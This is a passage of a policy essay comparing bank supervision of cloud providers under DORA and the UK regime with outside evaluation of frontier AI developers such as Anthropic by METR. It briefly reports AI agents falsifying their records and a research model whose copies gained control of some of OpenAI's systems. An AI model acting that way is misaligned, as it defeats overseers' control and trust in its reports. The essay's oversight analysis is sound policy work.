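2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer embeds more than one organisation, covering different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
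3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer may seek cuts only through a "time-limited redaction process", and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
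5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to employees one to one.

Several signatories run or work for evaluators, so they have a stake in these terms. The conditions are still sensible, and the second would also reduce the shared blind spots of a pooled audit. The third is the hardest to apply because a developer could describe nearly everything interesting about its training as intellectual property. Its effect therefore depends heavily on who decides which interests are "critical", and the signatories don't specify who that should be.

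They want such conditions to become enforced standards, and give the example of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. The Forum counts METR, SecureBio and another evaluator, Transluce, among the standard's early adopters. A standard saves each evaluator from negotiating alone with a much larger company, and anyone can copy it, unlike DNB's unpublished agreement with Microsoft. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on it.

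### Two evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the Forum's letter came out. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, attack them as an adversary would, and assess whether the models pursue the aims they should. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

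Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic was paying Accenture, the firm that would evaluate it. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and alarming findings about a leading model could hurt that work. If it sells much work based on Anthropic's models, it would fail the Forum's first condition.

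Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October. The company said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. It had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and talking to Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people on the METR team received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

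| | Banks' pooled audit | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | The banks | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The banks | METR's own funders, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too |
| Who controls the text | The auditors, after the provider checks the facts | METR, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Probably Anthropic has to approve it at first, since Accenture is a new evaluator |
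| Who gets the full version | The participating banks and their regulators | METR and Anthropic | Not announced |

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But to study Anthropic's closed models from the inside, METR needs the company's cooperation, as anyone else would, and that is much harder to replace than a donor.

Critics also question METR's personal ties. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. The companies reply that the field has always been small and that former staff know best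 how to test a model. Both views can be true, and disclosing the ties, as the Forum asks, is more practical than looking for experts with no ties to frontier developers.

### What METR could publish

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure that outsiders' new access produces useful results. Letting an evaluator work inside Anthropic does not by itself prove anything to anyone else. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

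METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is a good example because METR had excellent access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

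Readers can check part of this, because METR published its analysis of benchmark scores. In that analysis, Anthropic's rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold, or 1.4-fold if other developers' models were included. But most of METR's best evidence stayed private. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So outsiders know the conclusion and roughly how uncertain it is, but another expert can't examine all the evidence and argue for the 1.4-fold figure.

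Publishing the conclusion still had some value. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence wasn't false, but only someone who had read both versions could point out how close the estimate was to 2.

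The assessment's redactions also tested the argument about secrecy and power. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about them. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

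If Anthropic had shown the evidence to the committee in private, the arrangement would have resembled banking. White's letter doesn't mention that possibility. The committee is a weak stand-in for a bank supervisor because it can question companies and ministers in public but can't order an American developer to change anything. A company might also reasonably worry about leaks from a committee of politicians. Still, the refusal meant that confidentiality kept the evidence from legislators as well as rivals. The EU's AI Office might do better because it has the legal power to demand information.

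### Influence without a veto

A developer can affect a report without having any right to approve it. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assesses AI agents inside four companies. The companies could not approve or reject the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Each could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

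METR also held back by choice, explaining that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. It avoided drawing attention to comparisons between them, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A commenter under the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator with a legal right to return next year would have less reason to drop the borderline ones.

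The silent exit is the worst of these terms because it makes even favourable reports less informative. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find something serious in 20. If developers quietly withdraw from half of those 20, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 are bad. The rate of serious problems appears to be 11% instead of 20%, even though every published report is accurate. All four companies stayed in METR's exercise, so this didn't happen there, but readers of the next exercise's report can't know how many companies started.

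Announcing an assessment before it begins would largely solve the problem. It is now public knowledge that METR has a team at Anthropic, so if its reports stopped, people would ask why.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which records to ask for. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher who has been talking to an embedded evaluator. The developer says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says the evaluator needed the information to judge a risk.

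Outsiders couldn't tell who was right without knowing what the researcher had shared and what the rules allowed. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an evaluation agreement doesn't entitle every employee to share whatever they like. But the dismissal could hinder the evaluator's work whichever account was true, because an engineer who heard about it and wasn't sure what they were allowed to share would probably say less at the next interview.

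The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees they speak to. Under its fifth, conversations should be candid, but employees won't speak candidly if they could lose their jobs for it. An evaluation agreement could state in advance which subjects staff may discuss and through which channels, and protect anyone who stays within those limits from retaliation. In the example, the company and the researcher could then both use the agreement to show whether the researcher had broken a rule.

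### When the evaluator belongs to the government

A government evaluator avoids some of these problems because the developer doesn't choose it or pay its staff, and the government may have the power to act on its findings. The American evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), relies on unnamed sources and describes concerns about CAISSI's independence.

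Outsiders can't easily judge informal reporting. The White House has good reasons to want early news of a dangerous model, and a quick phone call may be the best way to get it. But it could also ask the centre to soften a finding, and informal arrangements leave few records of who asked for what. The administration isn't neutral about the outcome. According to Curi, the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself, and an official said that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability" to throttle them.

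This exposes a gap in the argument about secrecy and power. A confidential report to the White House reaches powerful people, but they may have political reasons to ignore it, and the public won't find out if they do. Euro-area banking supervision is partly protected against this because EU law forbids the ECB's supervisors from taking instructions from governments and makes the ECB answer to the European Parliament for its supervision. A recipient of secret findings should therefore be powerful and have to explain to somebody else what it did about them. Where no such recipient exists, the case for a right to publish applies to government evaluators too.

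### Redaction rules that don't leave the decision to the developer

Some redaction is necessary, so the practical question is who decides on each cut and for how long it lasts.

| Rule | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts what it likes, and the evaluator discloses that it did | Protects every secret, and warns readers | The evidence can disappear, as most of it did in METR's November assessment |
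| The developer may cut only on listed grounds | Rules out cuts made to avoid embarrassment | "Intellectual property" can cover almost anything |
| Each cut expires | Lets outsiders check the evidence eventually | The evidence may arrive after the decision it should have informed |
| A neutral arbiter settles disputes | Takes the last word away from the developer | Few people are both expert and unconnected |
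| A public authority gets the full version | Puts the evidence in front of somebody who can act | Depends on the authority's skill, secrecy and independence |
| The evaluator reads the full version and judges the cuts | Costs little and works now | The evaluator can complain but can't restore anything |

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. In its review of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR assessed the redactions against four criteria, beginning with their scope. Readers can learn from such a review whether the developer is abusing its right to redact, but the review doesn't help much when the developer has a good reason for every cut and the cuts still remove the evidence.

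The Forum's phrase "time-limited redaction process" most naturally means that the developer has a deadline for requesting cuts, which stops it from blocking a report by endlessly reviewing it. It could also mean that the cuts themselves expire. That would suit commercial secrets in AI, which lose their value quickly. If Anthropic really made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace, a training figure from 2026 may be of little use to a rival by 2028. But a method for getting past a weapons filter could stay dangerous for much longer, so expiry wouldn't suit it.

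An arbiter would be most useful when the information a developer wants to keep secret is also evidence for the evaluator's findings. Suppose an evaluator wants to report that a developer used 3.1 times as much computing power as the year before, and the developer objects. The arbiter could allow "between two and five times", which would reveal less to rivals but still let readers judge how much of the improvement came from more hardware. A retired judge might not think of this compromise, and an engineer who did may well have worked for one of the companies, so a panel with one of each might work better. The developer would have to show its secret to two more people, but this adds little risk once six evaluators have free use of its internal tools.

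These rules work better together. The developer could have ten working days to mark passages for removal and give a listed reason for each. The report would then come out with visible gaps. The arbiter would settle disputes, and cuts made for commercial reasons would expire after perhaps eighteen months. An authority bound by secrecy would have the full text from the first day. None of this requires new technology, and a developer could agree to nearly all of it by contract.

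An evaluator will hesitate to take a developer to an arbiter if the developer can decline to invite it back. Bank auditors don't have this worry, because the bank's right to audit lasts as long as the contract does. A developer could offer similar security by agreeing to host an evaluator for a fixed term of several years, with no right to end the arrangement early because of what the evaluator publishes.

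## Concentration risk and direct oversight of critical providers

A bank can audit its cloud provider while their contract lasts. If the provider resists, the bank's main threat is to leave, which is a weak threat when the bank can't easily switch. A supervisor can threaten to order banks to leave, but that isn't very believable when most of them depend on the same company. The European Union and Britain have therefore given public authorities direct powers over the most important providers.

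### One bank's dependence and the sector's

Concentration risk arises when one firm, or a whole sector, depends on very few providers. A bank can see when it relies on a single provider, and DORA requires it to consider that risk before signing a contract for a critical or important function. It is harder for a bank to see how concentrated the whole sector is, because banks don't normally know which providers their competitors use.

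Suppose four banks each divide three functions among three providers:

| | Payments | Online banking | Fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | A | B | C |
| Bank 2 | A | D | E |
| Bank 3 | A | F | G |
| Bank 4 | A | H | I |

Suppose four banks each split three functions among three providers, and all four use provider A for payments. If A fails, customers of all four banks can't make payments. Yet each bank looks diversified because no provider runs more than a third of its functions, and A has only four of the sector's twelve contracts.

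Now suppose every provider has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. Each bank then has a 1% chance of losing its payments system, whether or not it shares a provider with the others. If the four banks used different providers that failed independently, the chance of all four losing payments in the same year would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Because they all use A, the chance is one in 100. A bank that switched providers would pay for the move without reducing its own risk, so it has no reason to switch.

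Each bank even has a good reason to stay with A if A is the most reliable provider. It plausibly is, since the ECB thinks large providers may have privileged access to frontier models and the expertise to protect their customers with them (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026).

The table could also understate the dependence. If B, D and F rent their machines from A, much as Ohpen rents from Amazon, a failure at A would also stop online banking at three of the four banks.

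Figures on how much financial firms depend on a few cloud providers are incomplete. The British Treasury wrote in 2022 that more than 65% of UK financial firms had used the same four cloud providers in 2020. EconoTimes reports, without giving a percentage, that the ECB believes much of euro area banks' technology outsourcing is with a few large providers outside the EU.

About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, according to the ECB. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reports that third parties caused one third of ICT failures, citing the first annual report on incidents under DORA. The two figures count different things, since a technology failure need not be a cyber incident. Neither measures concentration, because a thousand small suppliers could cause as many incidents as three large ones. The ECB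 adds that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area's banking system.

### Why the threat to leave is weak

Paragraph 98 of the EBA's 2019 guidelines requires an outsourcing contract to let the bank terminate in cases including a breach by the provider, weaknesses in how it protects confidential data, and an instruction from the supervisor. Paragraph 99 requires terms that make it easier to move the work elsewhere, such as a transition period in which the old provider keeps the service running.

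For critical or important functions, paragraphs 106 to 108 also require a documented exit strategy. The bank has to identify alternatives, estimate the people and time it would need, and decide which warning signs should trigger an exit. It must test the plan where appropriate, but an analysis of the costs and timing can count as a test, so a bank can comply without ever having moved a program.

A hypothetical bank pays a provider €10 million a year, and the provider refuses to admit the bank's auditors. Moving to another provider would take three years and cost €60 million. If the bank values the audits at €3 million a year, it would need twenty years to recover the cost of moving to get them. The provider can calculate this too, so it has little reason to expect the bank to leave over the refusal. Even if the bank did decide to leave, it would depend on the provider for three more years,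 and the fault it was worried about would remain during that time.

Concentration also weakens the supervisor's threat. DNB's threat was believable in 2011, before most banks had moved to the cloud. If DNB now ordered one bank to leave a provider, the provider would lose only one customer, but ordering every bank in the example to leave A at once would stop the payments DNB was trying to protect.

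In February 2023, the US Treasury examined these problems in a report on financial firms' use of the cloud. It found that the market was concentrated in a few providers, which could give them more bargaining power, particularly over smaller banks. It also found that banks often got too little information from providers to judge the risks properly. But the Treasury couldn't determine from its data how much harm one provider's failure would do across the sector. For that, it would have needed to know which functions each bank had placed with which provider, and American regulators had no register of this information.

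In July 2024, the industry followed up through the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which represents American financial firms on security matters. Together with the Treasury, the council published several documents, including a common vocabulary and a guide to the issues banks should raise in cloud contracts. The guide would help a small bank's lawyer because it lists what larger banks have learned to ask for. But it is voluntary, so a provider that could refuse a small bank's requests in 2023 could still refuse them after the guide was published.

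### How DORA reaches the provider

The EU's approach starts with information that banks already have and ends with orders that only banks have to obey:

1. Every financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services, including the subcontractors behind its critical or important functions. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them on to the three European authorities: the EBA, ESMA, and EIOPA, which covers insurance and pensions.
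2. The authorities use the registers to judge which providers are critical. They consider how much a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the provider's customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace.
3. A provider that they intend to designate can object before they decide. They publish the list and update it every year.
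4. One of the three authorities becomes the provider's Lead Overseer. It is the authority whose sector accounts for the largest share of assets among the provider's financial customers.
5. A joint examination team, with staff from the European authorities and national supervisors, assesses the provider's risks and carries out examinations according to a plan.
6. The Lead Overseer can demand information, open an investigation and inspect the provider's premises.
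7. It then makes recommendations. The provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't.
8. National supervisors tell the banks that use the provider about the risks behind the recommendations, and the banks have to take these into account.
9. If a bank doesn't do enough, its supervisor can, as a last resort, order it to suspend the service or end the contract.

The registers are especially useful because they let the authorities assess a provider's importance without relying on the provider's own account. If the four banks in the example filed accurate registers, an official could sort the entries by function and find A in every payments row. The official could also see that B, D and F rely on A, which the banks might never have noticed.

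Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the authorities published the first list of 19 providers on 18 November 2025. Besides cloud companies, the list includes the European arms of Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, the telecoms company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

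The Lead Overseer's inspection team can enter business premises, copy records and ask the provider's representatives for explanations. It must normally give reasonable notice, but it can arrive unannounced if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

The powers are weaker outside the EU. Under Article 36, the Lead Overseer can inspect a site there only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object. Financial firms can keep using a listed provider based outside the EU only if it has an EU subsidiary within a year of being listed. The subsidiary gives the authorities a company to deal with, but the engineers they want to question may be in Seattle. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would have over American cloud companies through such subsidiaries.

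### What a provider loses by refusing

A provider that obstructs an information request, an investigation or an inspection can face a daily penalty. The most it can cost is

1% × (yearly worldwide turnover ÷ 365) × days of refusal, for up to six months.

A provider with a turnover of €100 billion takes in about €274 million a day, so the penalty is at most about €2.7 million a day. The payments would stop after six months, when the provider would have paid at most roughly €500 million, or 0.5% of its yearly turnover. The penalty could be much smaller if the authorities had to base it on the turnover of the European subsidiary they designated. A developer that refuses access under the EU's AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly turnover.

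Half a billion euros is still a lot to pay for refusing an inspection. The larger weakness is that the penalty covers only refusal to cooperate. A provider that hands over every document and admits every inspector, but then ignores every recommendation, pays nothing. If the provider's explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer can make public that it ignored the recommendations, which would be embarrassing for a company that markets itself as reliable.

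The authorities can't threaten to take away a provider's licence either. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, explains that a critical provider doesn't need one to operate. If a provider refuses to comply, supervisors therefore have to act against its customers. This last resort is least believable against the providers it was written for, because one criterion for designating a provider as critical is that its customers would struggle to replace it. It might work on a narrower scale. A supervisor could order banks to stop using one badly run database service, which they could replace within months, and let them keep everything else with the same provider.

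### The first year of oversight

The published results of the first year mostly concern setting up the system. The three authorities now run their oversight through a single joint directorate, which EBA's *DORA oversight* describes as working as "one team". In January 2026 they signed a cooperation agreement with the British regulators, according to Business Quarter. Before signing such an agreement, they must check that the other country protects confidential information as well as the EU does, and EIOPA lists the British rules as equivalent.

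EIOPA's September 2026 account of the regime contained no findings from examining any provider. The annual incident report that Walker covered is based on reports from financial firms, so it doesn't show what examiners found at Amazon or Microsoft.

This silence may mean that the examinations are unfinished. A team assigned its provider in November 2025 had to assess the risks and agree a plan before it could examine anything, and a serious examination of Amazon could easily take most of a year, as the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group's did. The authorities may also have made recommendations that the providers accepted. Those could stay private, because DORA requires disclosure only when a provider fails to respond or gives a poor reason for refusing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the oversight has led providers to fix anything.

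In their autumn 2026 risk update, described in EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities still named dependence on outside companies as a key vulnerability of the EU's financial system. This doesn't prove that direct oversight has failed, since examinations make a provider safer without giving banks more providers to choose from.

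### The British regime

Britain's equivalent came into force on 1 January 2025 but applied to no companies for its first eighteen months. The first designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026 (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

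Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* links the July decision to a major cloud outage in October 2025 and a January 2026 report on AI in financial services by Parliament's Treasury Committee. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority, on the reason for the regime. When the same providers serve thousands of firms, he said, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system."

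| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European authorities | The Treasury, after consulting the regulators |
| Providers designated | 19 | 9 |
| Who oversees | A Lead Overseer with a joint examination team | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, jointly |
| What the provider must do | Cooperate with examinations, and accept recommendations or explain why not | Obey the regulators' rules and directions |
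| Last resort | Supervisors order financial firms to stop using the service | Regulators restrict or ban the provider's services to financial firms |

The British rules bind the provider itself. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules to the high-level principles for financial firms. Providers must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. A British regulator that finds a weak backup system can order the provider to fix it, while a Lead Overseer in the EU can only recommend a fix.

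But the oversight covers only services whose failure would threaten the financial system, and Wraight reports that the Treasury expects the number of designations to stay small. As in the EU, the regulators will also find it hard to use a ban as a last resort, since barring Microsoft from serving British banks would cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent. Their day-to-day powers therefore matter much more than the ban, but these powers have existed in practice for less than five months.

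Under DORA, the designated providers pay for the examiners. The British regulators are still deciding how to recover the cost of their oversight and want views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### Dependence on a few AI developers

Financial firms' use of AI models has quickly become more concentrated. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The equivalent share for cloud services was 73%. These percentages count mentions, so they don't show how much a firm relied on each supplier, and the market may have changed since the survey.

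A shared model can keep running while giving every bank that uses it the same wrong answer, whereas a data centre failure is obvious because the banks' systems stop. If three banks use one model to check loan applications and it misreads a certain kind of payslip, an applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects will probably get the same answer from the other two. ECB research found that a common technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they applied it to different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

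Neither regime has designated a specialist AI developer, but Google Cloud is on both lists, and it sells banks access to Google's own frontier models. An examiner could already ask how Google keeps that service running and how it protects the data that banks send to it. It is much less clear whether the examiner could extend the inquiry to the people who trained the model, since the designated company is the cloud business.

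A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI might meet DORA's four criteria fairly soon. The same ECB research describes growing use of AI in credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and a bank could easily class some of these uses as critical or important. Many of the largest banks are likely to be customers, directly or through other software companies.

A developer's best argument against designation is on the replacement criterion, because some uses of a model are easy to move. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents can switch to a competitor's by changing a few settings and repeating its tests, which might take weeks. Moving a payments system between clouds takes longer. The argument is weaker once a bank has retrained a model on its own fraud cases and spent a year persuading its supervisor that the result is reliable, because switching would mean repeating most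 of that work.

If banks really can switch models in weeks, a supervisor's threat to make them suspend use of one is also more credible than a threat to make them stop using Amazon. Supervisors would then have the most power over developers whose models are easy to replace, and those developers least need to be designated as critical, at least for the sake of banks' resilience.

The registers should reveal some of the indirect use. A bank may hire a company to handle customer complaints without knowing that the company's staff paste every complaint into an AI model. According to Morrison Foerster, the EBA's new guidelines will also require banks to record technology subcontractors that underpin this kind of service when the service supports a critical or important function. The model's developer might then appear in the register for the first time.

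DORA lets a provider apply for designation instead of waiting for the authorities to choose it. According to the EBA, the provider must submit a reasoned case and pay a fee of €50,000, and the authorities must reply within six months. The AI companies that have expressed interest in joining could use this route, though they would have to satisfy the same criteria as providers the authorities choose.

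Volunteering for oversight could make commercial sense for a developer, as granting an audit right did for Microsoft, because the developer could tell every bank in Europe that financial authorities examine it. But customers might then assume that someone had checked whether the model was safe in general, when the examiners had checked only whether the service was secure and reliable enough for banks.

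### Designation criteria aimed at model risk

DORA's criteria measure how much the financial system would suffer if a service stopped. Many of the worst outcomes from a frontier model would happen while the service was working perfectly. A model that helps somebody make a weapon is available, fast and doing what the user asked. A legislator who wanted to designate developers because of such dangers would have to replace each criterion with something else:

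| DORA's criterion | Counterpart for model risk | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption if the provider fails | Harm that the model could cause through misuse or by its own actions | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, with safeguards off |
| Importance of the customers | Importance of the systems that the model can reach | Number of agents with access to power grids, hospitals or the developer's own research |
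| Reliance for critical or important functions | Reliance without human checks | Share of consequential actions that no person reviews beforehand |
| Difficulty of replacing the provider | Difficulty of stopping the model | Time needed to shut down every copy, which is impossible once the weights are public |

The two sets of criteria could give different results for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. It had no customers, so it would not have appeared in a bank's register and would have scored zero on every criterion in the left-hand column. It would have scored high on the counterparts, because hundreds of copies were acting with little supervision and had gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems. It was probably easier to stop than a public model, since OpenAI held all the copies and could deactivate them.

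These measures are much harder to collect than DORA's. An authority can count contracts without the provider's help, but it can't test a model for dangerous abilities without access to the model, and designation is supposed to provide that access. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by using the amount of computing used in training, together with the developer's revenue and spending. Those numbers are easy to obtain, but they are rough guides to danger. A small developer can train a model on another model's answers and get similar abilities with much less computing, and a very large model may lack dangerous abilities.

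A two-stage test would probably work better. A developer that trained a model using more than a certain amount of compute would have to let an authority run a fixed set of tests, which might take a few weeks. The results would determine whether the developer faced continuous oversight. DORA's authorities can likewise sort hundreds of suppliers by simple counts before they study a few closely.

Even if a threshold is based on computing power, an authority needs a source for the figures other than the developer. Cloud companies know who rents very large numbers of chips and for how long, so an authority could ask them to keep something like the banks' registers. Developers that train in their own data centres, including some of the largest developers, would not appear in these registers. To check what those developers report, an authority might have to use data on chip sales or electricity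 consumption.

### Concentration among evaluators

The definition of concentration risk also covers organisations that evaluate frontier models. Suppose four developers each invite three evaluators, one for biological weapons, one for hacking and one for models that escape human control. Each developer looks well examined, but if all four choose METR for the third subject, their results on it depend on one organisation's methods, as the four banks' payments depended on provider A. A flaw in how METR detects hidden reasoning would then produce the same false reassurance at all four companies.

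This is close to the present situation, since METR assessed four leading developers in early 2026. Using one evaluator made it possible to compare the developers, but it also meant that nobody outside those companies had comparable evidence to catch METR's mistakes.

If a regulator applied DORA's criteria to evaluators, METR might well qualify as critical. The most important developers rely on it for a critical function and would find it hard to replace. An attacker who broke into an evaluator with staff at several developers might learn about all of them at once. Checking evaluators' security therefore seems worthwhile, and a government could do it without judging their findings.

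There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator loses a large part of the field if one of them turns it away. A bank auditor who upsets one cloud provider still has thousands of other companies to audit. This dependence weakens the bargaining power that evaluators should have, given that developers wanting outside approval have few places to get it. METR's decision to avoid unflattering comparisons between companies suggests that it doesn't see itself as powerful.

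By a rough estimate, the field is short of people. Anthropic gave access to a METR team of six. If five developers each hosted a separate team of six for each of three kinds of risk, they would need 90 evaluators, not counting anyone to investigate incidents or check the evaluators' work. The AI Office's 40 safety staff have other duties, and the audits and verifications in the FRONTIER Act would need still more people.

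A law can create demand for evaluators much faster than universities and laboratories can train them. If it required more inspections than competent evaluators could carry out, developers would hire whoever was available, and the reports could become mere paperwork, like the certificates that the ECB criticised banks for relying on. It would be safer to begin with the few most capable models and widen the requirement as the number of evaluators grows.

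The joint examination teams could help make better use of a limited number of experts. No single European supervisor needs a complete staff of cloud engineers, because each can lend a few to a team. The British and American institutes could form a similar team with the AI Office to examine a developer for all three governments. They would first have to agree on who could see which information, as the European authorities did when they checked Britain's confidentiality rules. Joint teams would also further reduce the number of independent judgements, so at least one institute should keep running its own tests.

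An oversight authority could charge AI developers fees, as EU supervisors charge critical cloud providers under DORA, and use the money to train more evaluators. The fees would be compulsory, like the levies banks pay their supervisors, so a developer couldn't withhold them after a bad report. But developers could still hire the best evaluators as soon as the authority had trained them, so some of the money would have to go toward competitive salaries.

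## How well the banking record supports the comparison

The argument that evaluators should have inspection rights because bank supervisors have them runs like this:

1. Audit rights improved cloud providers' conduct, or at least what supervisors knew about it.
2. Developers stand to evaluators much as cloud providers stand to supervisors.
3. AI policy can reproduce whatever made the rights work in banking.
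4. Similar rights would therefore improve developers' conduct, or what outsiders know about it.

If one of the premises fails, advocates can no longer cite the banks' experience as evidence, though there may still be other good reasons to let evaluators in. For example, METR discovered on its third visit to OpenAI that agents had falsified their records, which counts in favour of inspection regardless of the banking record.

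### How often anyone inspects

Every year the ECB collects a register of outsourcing contracts from the large banks it supervises. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), 109 banks had 59,007 active contracts at the end of 2022, of which 29,022 covered critical functions. The banks judged that 3,507 of these critical contracts, or 12%, did not comply with the EBA's guidelines, and they had not audited 2,123 of those in the previous three years. The ECB called this a clear sign that the banks concerned were paying too little attention to the risks.

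That 60% probably overstates how often banks skip audits, because a missed audit may be the reason a bank marked a contract as non-compliant. But even if banks had audited every compliant contract, about 7% of all critical contracts would have gone three years without an audit. The figures also cover all outsourcing, and only about 15% of the contracts were for cloud services, so they don't show how often banks audit cloud providers such as Amazon. A year later, according to the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), non-compliance had fallen to 9.9%, but more contracts had gone over three years without an audit.

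Supervisors were slow to visit providers themselves. The Federal Reserve's first visit to Amazon, in April 2019, came more than seven years after DNB's circular. The Fed later began hiring more staff for such examinations. In Europe, the joint examination teams have published no findings from their first year.

There is some evidence that supervision of banks' technology has improved. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes follow-up report on ICT risk assessment under the SREP* (2026) describes "notable improvements" since 2022 in how supervisors assess banks' technology risks. But the EBA was reviewing how supervisors assess banks, not cloud providers, and DORA took effect in the same period, so little of the improvement can be attributed to audit rights.

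Supervisors know more than they did in 2011. They can see which banks use which providers, how many contracts are critical and where the work is done. Nearly all of this comes from registers that banks fill in, and none of it required anyone to enter a data centre. On the public evidence, the right to demand information has been more useful to supervisors than the right to inspect.

### Capital One, 2019

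Between March and July 2019, an intruder took the personal data of 106 million people from a Capital One database on Amazon's cloud. Prosecutors charged a former Amazon employee. According to Insurance Journal, the Fed's examiners visited Amazon during the breach and didn't know about it.

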